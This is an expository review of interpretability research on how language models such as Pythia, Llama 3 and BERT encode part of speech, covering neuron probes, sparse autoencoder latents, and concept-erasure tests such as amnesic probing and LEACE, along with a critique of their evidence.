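*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studies seven language models from Pythia, an open family built for research, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It defines a neuron as a value right after the nonlinear step in a layer's MLP, the block that processes each word's vector separately. The sixteen part-of-speech tasks use about 281,000 English tokens (words or pieces of words). One token in five has the tag being tested, so a probe that always predicts the tag gets an F1 of 0.33.

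For each feature and layer, the researchers trained probes limited to between 1 and 256 neurons, and kept the score from the best layer. The curves of score against number of neurons show how few neurons are enough, but not which layer concentrates part of speech the most. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and for facts about people, but for part of speech the curves were much the same at every model size. The researchers' explanation is that grammar helps so much in predicting text that even the smallest model learns it.

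The probe's similar accuracy across model sizes also suggests that individual neurons line up with part of speech to some degree. A layer has 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. If part of speech lay along directions unrelated to the neurons, any eight neurons would hold a much smaller share of it in the wider layer, and the probe should do worse there, but it did about as well. One might expect some alignment because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. The evidence is indirect, though, because the wider layers belong to better models. The paper tested alignment directly only for compound terms, in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, where single neurons were better predictors than single random combinations of neurons.

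Two neurons in the largest model align with grammar, but neither corresponds to "verb" as a treebank defines it. One, in layer 8, fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. The other, in layer 9, fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives.

When a probe needs several neurons to find verbs, there are two possible reasons. The neurons may be polysemantic, so that only their sum identifies verbs (superposition), or each may respond to a narrower class, such as passives or infinitives. Firing patterns can distinguish the two, because several of the neurons fire together on any given verb under superposition, but only one or two fire if each covers a narrower class. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes this check for athletes, where separate neurons responded to different sports, but not for verbs.

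### Undoing the overlap

A sparse autoencoder tries to give each overlapping direction a unit of its own, called a latent. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the model's activation vector for one token, z is the code, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix W_e has one row per latent, and the encoder compares each row with h. The decoder matrix W_d has one column per latent, which is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. The function f keeps values from going below zero. Training keeps the language model fixed and reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ.

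Without a further constraint, the autoencoder could copy h into a few thousand latents, copy it back out, and learn nothing. Two common methods prevent this by making the latents sparse. A lasso penalty raises the training loss for every active latent, while TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The pentagon's scoring rule is a sparse autoencoder with two-component inputs and five latents. The tag directions are the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, and −0.447 is the encoder's bias. For a noun, the latent vector z is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the noun vector exactly. In a real model, the directions are unknown and have to be learned in training.

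An autoencoder learns its own directions, so the choice of axes for the activations doesn't matter much. If we rotated every activation vector, we could rotate the encoder and decoder to match and get the same latents.

Sparse coding of word vectors is older than large language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attempts on word2vec and GloVe vectors. In one from 2015, people saw a group of words that score highly on the same component, plus one word that didn't belong, and had to pick out the odd one. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original components and 71% with sparse ones. Sparse codes therefore tend to be easier to interpret, but this test measures whether a group of words makes sense to people and doesn't test for grammar.

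Sparsity also pushes latents towards narrow meanings. To represent "dog", an autoencoder could use one latent for "noun" and another for "dog", or a single "dog" latent whose direction includes the noun direction. The second option activates fewer latents, so training favours it. A general noun latent can then fail to fire on common nouns, a fault called absorption. If part of speech behaves this way, a tag will correspond to many latents even when the language model represents it along one direction.

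### Seventeen tags in Llama 3

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, counted how many latents each tag takes. They ran Llama 3 on GUM, a treebank of 14,353 English sentences and 252,284 words from sources such as academic papers, blogs and legal texts. They encoded the activations from layer 30, close to the output, with a publicly available sparse autoencoder. All but 826 of its 131,072 latents fired on at least one word.

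Two details of the set-up limit how well any probe can do. Unlike BERT, Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector for "back" can't reflect whether "seat" comes next. When the model splits a word into pieces, Bondielli and colleagues use the vector of the first piece, which doesn't include the word's ending.

They first trained a probe for each tag, using logistic regression with a lasso penalty to separate words with that tag from all others. In five-fold cross-validation, F1 was high for most tags and highest for punctuation. Closed classes mostly scored higher than open ones, and nouns and verbs scored highest among the open classes. Symbols and X, the tag for words that fit no other category, had the lowest scores, probably because they are rare.

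The probes still used many latents. The noun probe gave non-zero weights to 10,043 of them, the verb probe to 7,404 and the coordinating-conjunction probe to 645. To measure the size of the core group, Bondielli and colleagues ranked each tag's latents by positive weight and computed the coverage of the top k:

Cov(k) = (1/|T|) Σ 1[at least one of the top k latents is above zero on word t]

The sum runs over the set T of words with the tag, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The group size is the smallest k for which coverage reaches 0.95.

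Finally, they merged the seventeen groups into a compact set of 498 latents, 12% of which belong to more than one tag's group, and trained one probe on this set to choose among all the tags. The table gives each group's size, calculated from percentages in the paper, and the compact probe's F1.

| Tag | Class | Latents for 95% coverage | F1 with the compact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | Closed | 4 | 0.96 |
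| Punctuation | Other | 7 | 0.96 |
| Particle | Closed | 8 | 0.88 |
| Determiner | Closed | 11 | 0.94 |
| Numeral | Closed | 12 | 0.90 |
| Adposition | Closed | 16 | 0.91 |
| Subordinating conjunction | Closed | 17 | 0.75 |
| Pronoun | Closed | 20 | 0.94 |
| Symbol | Other | 26 | 0.49 |
| Auxiliary | Closed | 28 | 0.92 |
| Noun | Open | 34 | 0.90 |
| Interjection | Open | 38 | 0.52 |
| Verb | Open | 52 | 0.90 |
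| Proper noun | Open | 60 | 0.83 |
| Adverb | Open | 72 | 0.81 |
| Adjective | Open | 81 | 0.85 |
| X | Other | 82 | 0.24 |

Every closed class has a smaller group than every open class. The probes for closed classes also rely more on single latents. One latent dominates the determiner probe, with a weight of about 5.5, while the largest weight in the adjective probe is 0.80.

The F1 scores in the table are probably a little too high. They cover 177,410 words, about 70% of the treebank, so they almost certainly include the words that Bondielli and colleagues used to choose the latents. The compact probe had an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.76 in cross-validation, compared with 0.89 and 0.81 on the 177,410 words.

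The 498 latents are a small share of the autoencoder (0.4%), but the autoencoder is 32 times as wide as the model's own vector, and most of its latents have nothing to do with grammar. A linear probe needs at most sixteen directions for seventeen tags, so 498 is large by comparison, which suggests that the latents divide the tags into much finer pieces.

### What coverage misses

Coverage measures whether some latent fires on a tag's words, but not whether it also fires on other words. A latent that fired on every word in the treebank would give any tag a coverage of 100% at k = 1. Large groups can also reach the threshold largely by chance. If 34 latents each fired on a random 10% of all words, 97% of nouns would activate at least one of them, and so would 97% of other words. The probe gives higher weights to latents that fire more strongly on the tag's words than on others, so ranking latents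 by probe weight makes such cases less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

A latent that detects a single word also counts towards coverage. Suppose a text has 100 conjunctions, of which 60 are "and", 25 are "but" and 12 are "or". Three latents that each respond to one of these words cover 97% of the conjunctions, though none represents conjunctions as a class. Bondielli and colleagues accept this, and read the ordering of the tags mainly as a measure of how varied each tag's words are, not as evidence that the model represents some tags more abstractly than others.

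To test for latents that fire too widely, they used words from the treebank's held-out test portion. For each pair of tags c and c′, they computed M(c, c′), the share of words with tag c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ fires. The diagonal entries, which show whether each group still works on new words, are above 0.92 for every tag except symbols (0.89) and X (0.73). The other entries show how often a group fires on words with a different tag. A group with a latent that fires on every word would have a 1 in every row of its column, so the matrix reveals such latents, which coverage does not detect.

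They then summarise each row with a distinctiveness score:

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

where the sum runs over all seventeen groups. The score would be 0.06 if every group fired on every word. The average is 0.27. The denominator is easier to interpret than the score itself, because it equals the average number of groups that fire on a word with tag c. For nouns it is 0.949/0.336 = 2.8, so a typical noun sets off its own group and nearly two others. The figure is 4.3 for pronouns and 9.9 for interjections.

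A distinctiveness of 1 means that no other tag's latents fire on a tag's words, not that the tag's own latents fire only on those words, as Bondielli and colleagues interpret it. Suppose the adjective group fired on every word and all the other groups were perfect. Adjectives would score 1, because no other group fires on them, while every other tag would score 0.5. The score therefore penalises the other tags for the adjective group's excess firing. An overly broad group can be found by reading down the columns of the matrix.

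Much of the overlap makes linguistic sense. Adjectives activate the groups for nouns, adverbs and proper nouns. Subordinating conjunctions activate the group for adpositions because words such as "after" and "since" can be either. Verbs overlap with nouns because words such as "drink" can be either. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the trouble with interjections to words such as "like", "well" and "God", which the treebank tags as interjections only in some uses.

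Bondielli and colleagues also built short sentences around 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "There is a dog" and "I walk". The group for the correct part of speech fired on 94% of the words, but about five groups fired per word, so only 19% of the groups that fired were correct. Some of these latents respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever it is. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, latents that had fired on "I" fired on "1" instead. Adding an adjective, as in "There is a loyal dog", activated more latents in the adjective group, though some were already active without one.

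### Words or categories?

Several baselines help to show what the latents add.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents, with a random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 498 randomly chosen latents | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The random tags are a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task. From the gap of 34 points in accuracy, Bondielli and colleagues conclude that a word's identity plays only a minor role. That is hard to accept, because a probe does as well on the embeddings as on the latents from layer 30, even though each embedding depends only on the word's first piece and not on the rest of the sentence. A probe on the original activations in layer 30 does four points better, probably because of context, which the autoencoder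 seems to lose. The probes on the embeddings and the latents may not get the same words right, but their equal scores make a large contribution from abstract grammar in the latents unlikely.

The last row is more favourable to the latents. A probe on 498 random latents is only slightly better than answering "noun" every time, which would get about 17% right. Replacing half of the compact set with random latents lowers accuracy from 0.87 to 0.69. By contrast, Fan and colleagues reached 0.92 with 100 random BERT neurons. Part of speech is therefore confined to fewer units in the autoencoder than in BERT. Some of that follows from sparsity, because a latent that is off for nearly every word can't help classify many of them.

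The pattern also varies with depth. The compact set has 530 latents at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, and accuracy stays between 0.87 and 0.88. Bondielli and colleagues call this stable, which is true of the totals but not of the individual tags. Adpositions go from 71 latents at layer 2 to 16 at layer 30, while nouns go from 12 to 34. So at layer 2 adpositions, a closed class, have a much larger group than nouns, the most common open class, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. Average distinctiveness rises from 0.15 at layer 2 to 0.32 at layer 15, so the groups are much less specific near the input.

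### Categories that don't match the tags

Studies of other grammatical properties also find units that don't match textbook categories neatly. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied singular and plural by training autoencoders on the output of every attention and MLP block in the smallest Pythia model. One latent that looked like a marker for plural nouns turned out to respond to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the choice of a plural verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb.

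They also found that latents for the plural had more effect on the model's choice of verb than latents for the singular, with similar results in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They suggest that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. This would be a problem for coverage, which counts only latents that fire. If a model treated some part of speech as the default and marked only the exceptions, that part of speech would seem to need many latents, even though the model represented it simply.

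A model may also have units for agreement in general that cut across several parts of speech. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units that respond most to each of 67 English constructions in seven open models. They found overlapping sets of units for agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to.

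### Are latents better than ordinary probes and neurons?

If latents matched the model's own concepts, probes on latents should have an advantage, especially when training data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and recognising basketball players. They used activations from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1. For each task, they tuned five ordinary methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They also trained logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

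They then tested whether adding the latents to the five methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including latents slightly lowered the average test score. Adding latents gave no average gain when there were few examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, the latent probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

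The result agrees with the four points that Bondielli and colleagues lost when they moved from activations to latents. They don't claim that latents make better probes, only that latents break the information into pieces one can examine. Kantamneni and colleagues doubt part of that advantage too, since simple baselines gave them similar insights into flaws in their datasets.

Better autoencoders may not close the gap by themselves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes sparse probing, absorption and removing unwanted knowledge from a model. Autoencoders that improve on the usual training measures often do no better on these tests. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares latents with known concepts, each a word in a grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. TopK autoencoders matched these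 concepts less well than autoencoders trained with the concepts as labels. This is unsurprising, since nothing in an ordinary autoencoder's training specifically favors the categories a linguist would choose.

The case for autoencoders also rests on the belief that ordinary neurons are too entangled to use, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge. They studied how Llama 3.1 chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after openings like "The secretaries near the cars". They searched for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit is fixed at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons preserved it almost perfectly, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, and sets of latents had to be about as large. (They count a neuron separately at each word of the sentence, so the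 number of distinct neurons may be lower still.)

Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they measured neurons at the MLP's output, after the model has compressed the neurons' values into its 4,096-number vector. The sets had to be about 100 times as large there. A less noisy estimate of each unit's influence removed the rest of the latents' advantage. The experiment tests verb agreement, not part of speech, and it selects units by their effect on the output rather than their association with a label.

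Bondielli and colleagues compared their latents with all 4,096 components of Llama's running vector, where the axes have little special meaning, but not with small sets of MLP neurons, which could turn out to be as compact as the latents. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) comes closest to that test. It searched the 14,336 neurons in each of Llama 3's 32 layers for ones associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and a classifier could reliably predict the tag from the neurons with the strongest associations. But the tag was that of the next word, which the model had yet to produce, so the result doesn't show how many neurons it takes to identify the part of speech of a word the model has already processed.

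## Does the model use the components that a probe picks out?

The evidence suggests that the model uses only some of them. BERT and larger language models predict words noticeably worse once researchers remove part of speech from their vectors, so they do use it. But a probe can also detect properties that don't affect a model's output, and the components that help a probe most are often not the ones that affect the model most.

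Phrase boundaries in BERT are a clear case of unused information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that a probe on the last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to how much removing the property hurt word prediction. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries only in earlier layers, so what the probe finds in the last layer may be left over.

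### Projecting a direction out

To test for use, researchers change the vectors and see whether the output changes. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It starts with an ordinary linear probe. For two classes, the probe has one list of weights w, and the method subtracts from every vector x its part along w:

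x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Now w · x′ = 0 for every word, so the probe gives all words the same score. The method then trains a new probe on the changed vectors, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats the majority-class baseline. With K tags, each round removes up to K directions.

One round of projection is often too few to remove the part-of-speech information. In the earlier pair of components, component 1 is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and component 2 is the same noise. The first probe subtracts component 2 from component 1. Projecting out that direction replaces both components with their average, which is the noise plus ½ for nouns and the noise minus ½ for verbs. A second probe still gets Φ(0.5/2) = 60% of the words right, so the method removes its direction too, which leaves nothing of either component.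 The noise is lost as well, although it was unrelated to part of speech and could have been useful, for instance if it tracked word frequency.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method by trying to remove gender from static GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only the information that a linear probe can use.

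### BERT without part of speech

In an approach they call amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT's last layer and passed the changed vectors to the step that outputs words. Removing any directions from a vector can make the predictions worse, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back as 32 extra numbers per word and retrained the output step. If the predictions recover, the missing labels explain the damage.

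| | 12 coarse tags | 45 fine tags | Phrase starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed, of 768 | 264 | 585 | 36 |
| Word prediction, intact BERT | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| After removing the property | 61.9% | 12.3% | 94.2% |
| After removing random directions | 89.7% | 56.5% | 93.8% |
| After giving the labels back | 97.3% | 92.7% | 97.0% |

Removing the coarse tags lowers the score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than five. The scores in the last row are a little inflated, because the same extra numbers and retraining raise an intact BERT by three or four points. Compared with that raised score, the loss of the coarse tags explains nearly all of the drop, but the loss of the fine tags leaves about five points unexplained, so removing them took out something else too.

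In these tests, BERT sees the word that it has to output, so its 94% accuracy comes mostly from copying. Hiding the word makes the test more like BERT's training. With the word hidden, removing the coarse tag information lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowers it to 54.6%.

The loss varies widely by part of speech. With hidden words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense because knowing that a hidden word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

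### Removal in one step

Removing 264 directions to erase twelve tags seems excessive, and it is. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. In one direction the proof is short. The usual losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all the averages coincide, the probe might as well see the same vector for every word. (The theorem concerns the loss. A lucky cut-off can still beat the baseline on accuracy, but ordinary training won't look for it.)

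It is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already projected out the difference between two class averages in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For gender, this single projection did about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the rest of the space less. LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors:

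r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the space so that all directions vary equally and independently, P projects onto the directions in which the class averages differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The table shows the results of applying all three methods to the pair of components above, where s is a word's noise.

| Method | Noun becomes | Verb becomes | Mean squared change |
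|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s + 1, s) | (s − 1, s) | 0 |
| Iterative projection | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Mean projection | (0, s) | (0, s) | 5 |
| LEACE | (s, s) | (s, s) | 1 |

LEACE uses component 2 to work out how much of component 1 is noise, and subtracts only the part that depends on the tag.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran amnesic probing with these methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, and its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

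| Method | Directions, coarse tags | Word prediction | Directions, fine tags | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection, 2020 | 264 | 61.9% (89.7%) | 585 | 12.3% (56.5%) |
| Iterative projection, 2025 | 240 | 73.0% (90.2%) | 765 | 14.6% (4.9%) |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% (94.1%) | 45 | 65.4% (93.9%) |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% (94.0%) | 45 | 71.0% (94.0%) |

For the fine tags, the 2025 run of the iterative method removed 765 of 768 directions, leaving almost nothing of the vectors. The random control did even more harm, so this result is not evidence that the model uses those directions. Mean projection and LEACE both do clearly more harm than the random control, but they give smaller estimates of how much the model relies on part of speech. Removing the coarse tags lowered BERT's score by 32 points in the original measurement but by only four with LEACE, so most of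 the original damage probably came from removing other information.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also find that the loss is mainly in determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, with little or no effect on verbs. Their percentages for each class seem to be based on very few words (the determiner figures are consistent with a sample of 34), so they confirm the earlier pattern only roughly.

### Removal from every layer

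A language model recomputes its vectors at each layer, so a property removed once may return. Belrose and colleagues therefore remove it from the input to every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit the removal formula for each layer in order, from first to last, because changing one layer's vectors alters the next layer's, and a formula fitted to the intact model would no longer fit. The iterative method would not work here, because its damage would accumulate across layers until the model's output was incoherent.

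"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models, using tags from an automatic tagger, and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that uses only each token's frequency.

| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
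|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech in a linear form. The random control supports this conclusion, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Two of the Pythia models in the table do worse than a baseline that ignores context, and losing part of speech alone shouldn't cause that. The scrubbed vectors may be unlike any that the later layers received in training. The effect also depends on the scrubbing formula. LLaMA 7B's loss rose to 1.73 with theirs, but to 3.24 with a similar one that ignores correlations between components.

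### Does the number of directions measure spread?

The number of directions removed may not measure how widely part of speech is spread across an embedding. *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors* (Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2021) applied the iterative method to skip-gram vectors with 200 components. A linear probe fell to the baseline only after five rounds of removing 40 directions each, which removed all 200. If this count measured spread, every direction in the embedding would carry part of speech.

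But LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions for K tags, whatever the embedding. For 18 tags in BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 directions, a count that mostly reflects the number of tags. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360, which mostly reflects the method, and a probe still scored above the baseline.

Neither number can replace the accuracy curve, because the curve shows how few components are enough, while removal measures how much must be deleted before no part-of-speech signal is left. These amounts can be very different, as in the example of a hundred weak components. Any 42 of them classify 90% of the words correctly, but all hundred must be deleted to bring the probe down to 50%, since even the last one gives 58%. Projecting out a single direction, their sum, lowers accuracy to 50% in one step. In practice the iterative method would take more rounds even here,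 because a probe trained on a limited number of words finds that direction only approximately, so projecting it out leaves some of the signal behind. For individual components, the closest equivalent of removal is the reversed accuracy curve.

### Shifting neurons instead of deleting them

Antverg and Belinkov tested individual neurons in multilingual BERT in this way, for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in English, Spanish and French. They compared the neuron rankings from probe weights, the greedy Gaussian search and Probeless. For each ranking, they changed the top k neurons in one layer and ran the remaining layers to produce a word.

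In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the output. When errors appeared, the wrong outputs were mostly common words such as "and", or mostly meaningless punctuation once 600 or 700 neurons were zeroed. Zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

They then shifted neurons towards another class. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they changed each selected neuron h to

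h + α [q(feminine) − q(masculine)]

where q is the neuron's average value for that class. The multiplier α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to 0 down the ranking. A success is a prediction that keeps the dictionary form of the original word but changes the attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made" in a test of tense. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2 changed the gender of 37% of the Spanish predictions in this way. In total, 49% of the predictions were wrong, so some of the shifts did other damage. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced errors in 1% of predictions and never the intended change.

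The table shows the success rate in layer 2 and the number of neurons at which it stopped growing.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Gaussian search | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60 neurons) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking, which worked best for probes with few components, does worst in this test, while Probeless, usually the weakest for probing, mostly does best. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. Part of Probeless's lead may come from the design of the test. Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between class averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same gap, so Probeless picks the neurons that will move furthest.

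The shifts are also very large, with the top neuron moving by eight times the gap between the class averages, probably far outside its usual range. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to these neurons, but not that the neurons determine a word's gender at their ordinary values. Still, shifting random neurons had little effect and shifting the bottom-ranked ones had none, so the response is specific to some neurons.

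### Collateral damage

The main objection to removal is that the probe may use features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the right features alone give 100% accuracy.

Suppose component 1 depends on part of speech and component 2 on topic. Most nouns are at (1, 1) and most verbs at (−1, −1), but a few nouns are at (3, −1) and a few verbs at (−3, 1). Component 1 separates the two classes perfectly, with a gap of 2. But a probe trained to maximize the gap weights both components equally, which gives a gap of 2√2, or about 2.8. Projecting out the probe's direction moves all the typical words to (0, 0). A model that used only component 2 would then lose the topic of most words, and its errors would look like evidence that it had used part of speech.

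Kumar and colleagues found that as the correlation between a model's task and the removed property grew, the iterative method destroyed more of what the task needed, until the model was guessing at random. LEACE does not train a probe, but it still has to make every component uncorrelated with the tag, so if topic correlates with part of speech in the text, it must remove some topic information too.

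Giving the correct labels back is only a partial answer, because labels can't restore unrelated information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) test interventions more directly in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They train separate probes to check whether an intervention completely changes the target property and leaves another one alone. Their test case is BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [opens] the door", where the target is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and the other property is the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

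Every method traded one goal against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that switch a property to another value, such as singular to plural, were far more reliable than methods that erase it, and the more reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that the best-known criticisms apply mainly to erasure. They tested two erasure methods, the iterative one and a slower relative of LEACE, but not LEACE itself. Their result fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding that shifting neurons worked and zeroing them didn't.

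### Rebuilding in later layers

A later layer can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy compared with the intact model. Removal from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. With hidden words, removal from the early layers lowered accuracy more, and after removal at layer 2 later probes reached only 33% to 42%. Later layers can rebuild the tags because the projection removes only what is linearly readable, and a layer's nonlinear steps can make the rest readable again. A small drop after removing a property from one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

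Scrubbing every layer partly addresses this. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to scrub syntactic information from models trained on translation and on turning sentences into formal meanings. Probes on the final encoder layer could then recover almost none of it (at most 9.7% accuracy), while word-by-word translation got only slightly worse. This also suggests that little of the syntax these models used was in nonlinear form.

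### Tests from 2026

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) drop the probe in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, because a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not be the one the model uses. They compute which change to a vector most quickly raises the model's score for "are" relative to "is", and move the vector that way. On Canby and colleagues' measure, this method beat methods that depend on probes in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a small Pythia model. It has a weakness as a test of what the model uses, because in the last layer the computed direction is just the difference between the output vectors of "are" and "is". Following that direction always favours "are", whatever the model normally relies on to choose.

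*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also tested removal on sparse-autoencoder latents in GPT-2, using sentences where the model must predict which of two names comes next. Each of the ten latents tested responds to a particular name. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 on average when the latent's name was the answer, compared with an average preference of 3.71, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing fifteen at once still left 98% of the answers correct, so the latents contribute to the answer, but the model can usually get it right without them.

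*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets stricter conditions for latents that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing them should make the model more tolerant of ungrammatical sentences, leave its response to grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. As a control, the researchers remove an equal number of random latents. The same design would suit the part-of-speech latents in Llama 3, which Bondielli and colleagues chose by how well they predict the tags.

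### Use in a static embedding

Skip-gram has no layers after the word vector that could use or rebuild a component, so "use" has to mean an effect on the model's dot-product scores and training loss.

In the invented embedding, the context vector of "the" was (1, −1, 0), and the model gave "the" a probability of 0.73 as a neighbour of "bread". Projecting out the direction (1, −1, 0) lowers the score from 1 to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The loss for this pair rises from 0.31 to 0.69, so the model was using the distinction. In general, projecting a direction out of the word vectors changes the scores exactly as projecting it out of the context vectors does. A direction can therefore affect the scores only if both sets of vectors have a component along it, and a probe uses only one set.

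Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. They trained 200-component skip-gram vectors on a sample of Wikipedia, used the iterative method to remove information about linguistic labels, let the output side of the model adapt, and measured how much the model's loss rose. They did the same with BERT's last layer.

| Labels removed | Share of the text's information (ρ) | Rise in loss, skip-gram | Rise in loss, BERT |
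|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.18 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 17 universal part-of-speech tags | 0.32 | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 0.36 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| OntoNotes part-of-speech tags | 0.42 | 2.04 | 0.87 |

ρ is the entropy of the labels divided by the entropy of the text, and one can estimate it without any embedding. Nikoulina and colleagues prove that, above some threshold, removing all information about the labels from a vector must raise the loss at least roughly in proportion to ρ. Both models follow the predicted order. The theorem applies to any model that predicts words well, so it explains why part of speech matters in skip-gram but doesn't imply that skip-gram has anything like a category of nouns.

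The skip-gram column probably overstates the role of part of speech. Babazhanova and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, had to remove all 200 directions to erase the OntoNotes tags from vectors of the same size. If the earlier experiment also removed all 200, the rise of 2.04 in loss came from deleting the whole vector. Removing named entities, which took only 57 directions, still raised it by 1.33, and neither result has a random-direction control. Repeating the test with LEACE would settle much of this.

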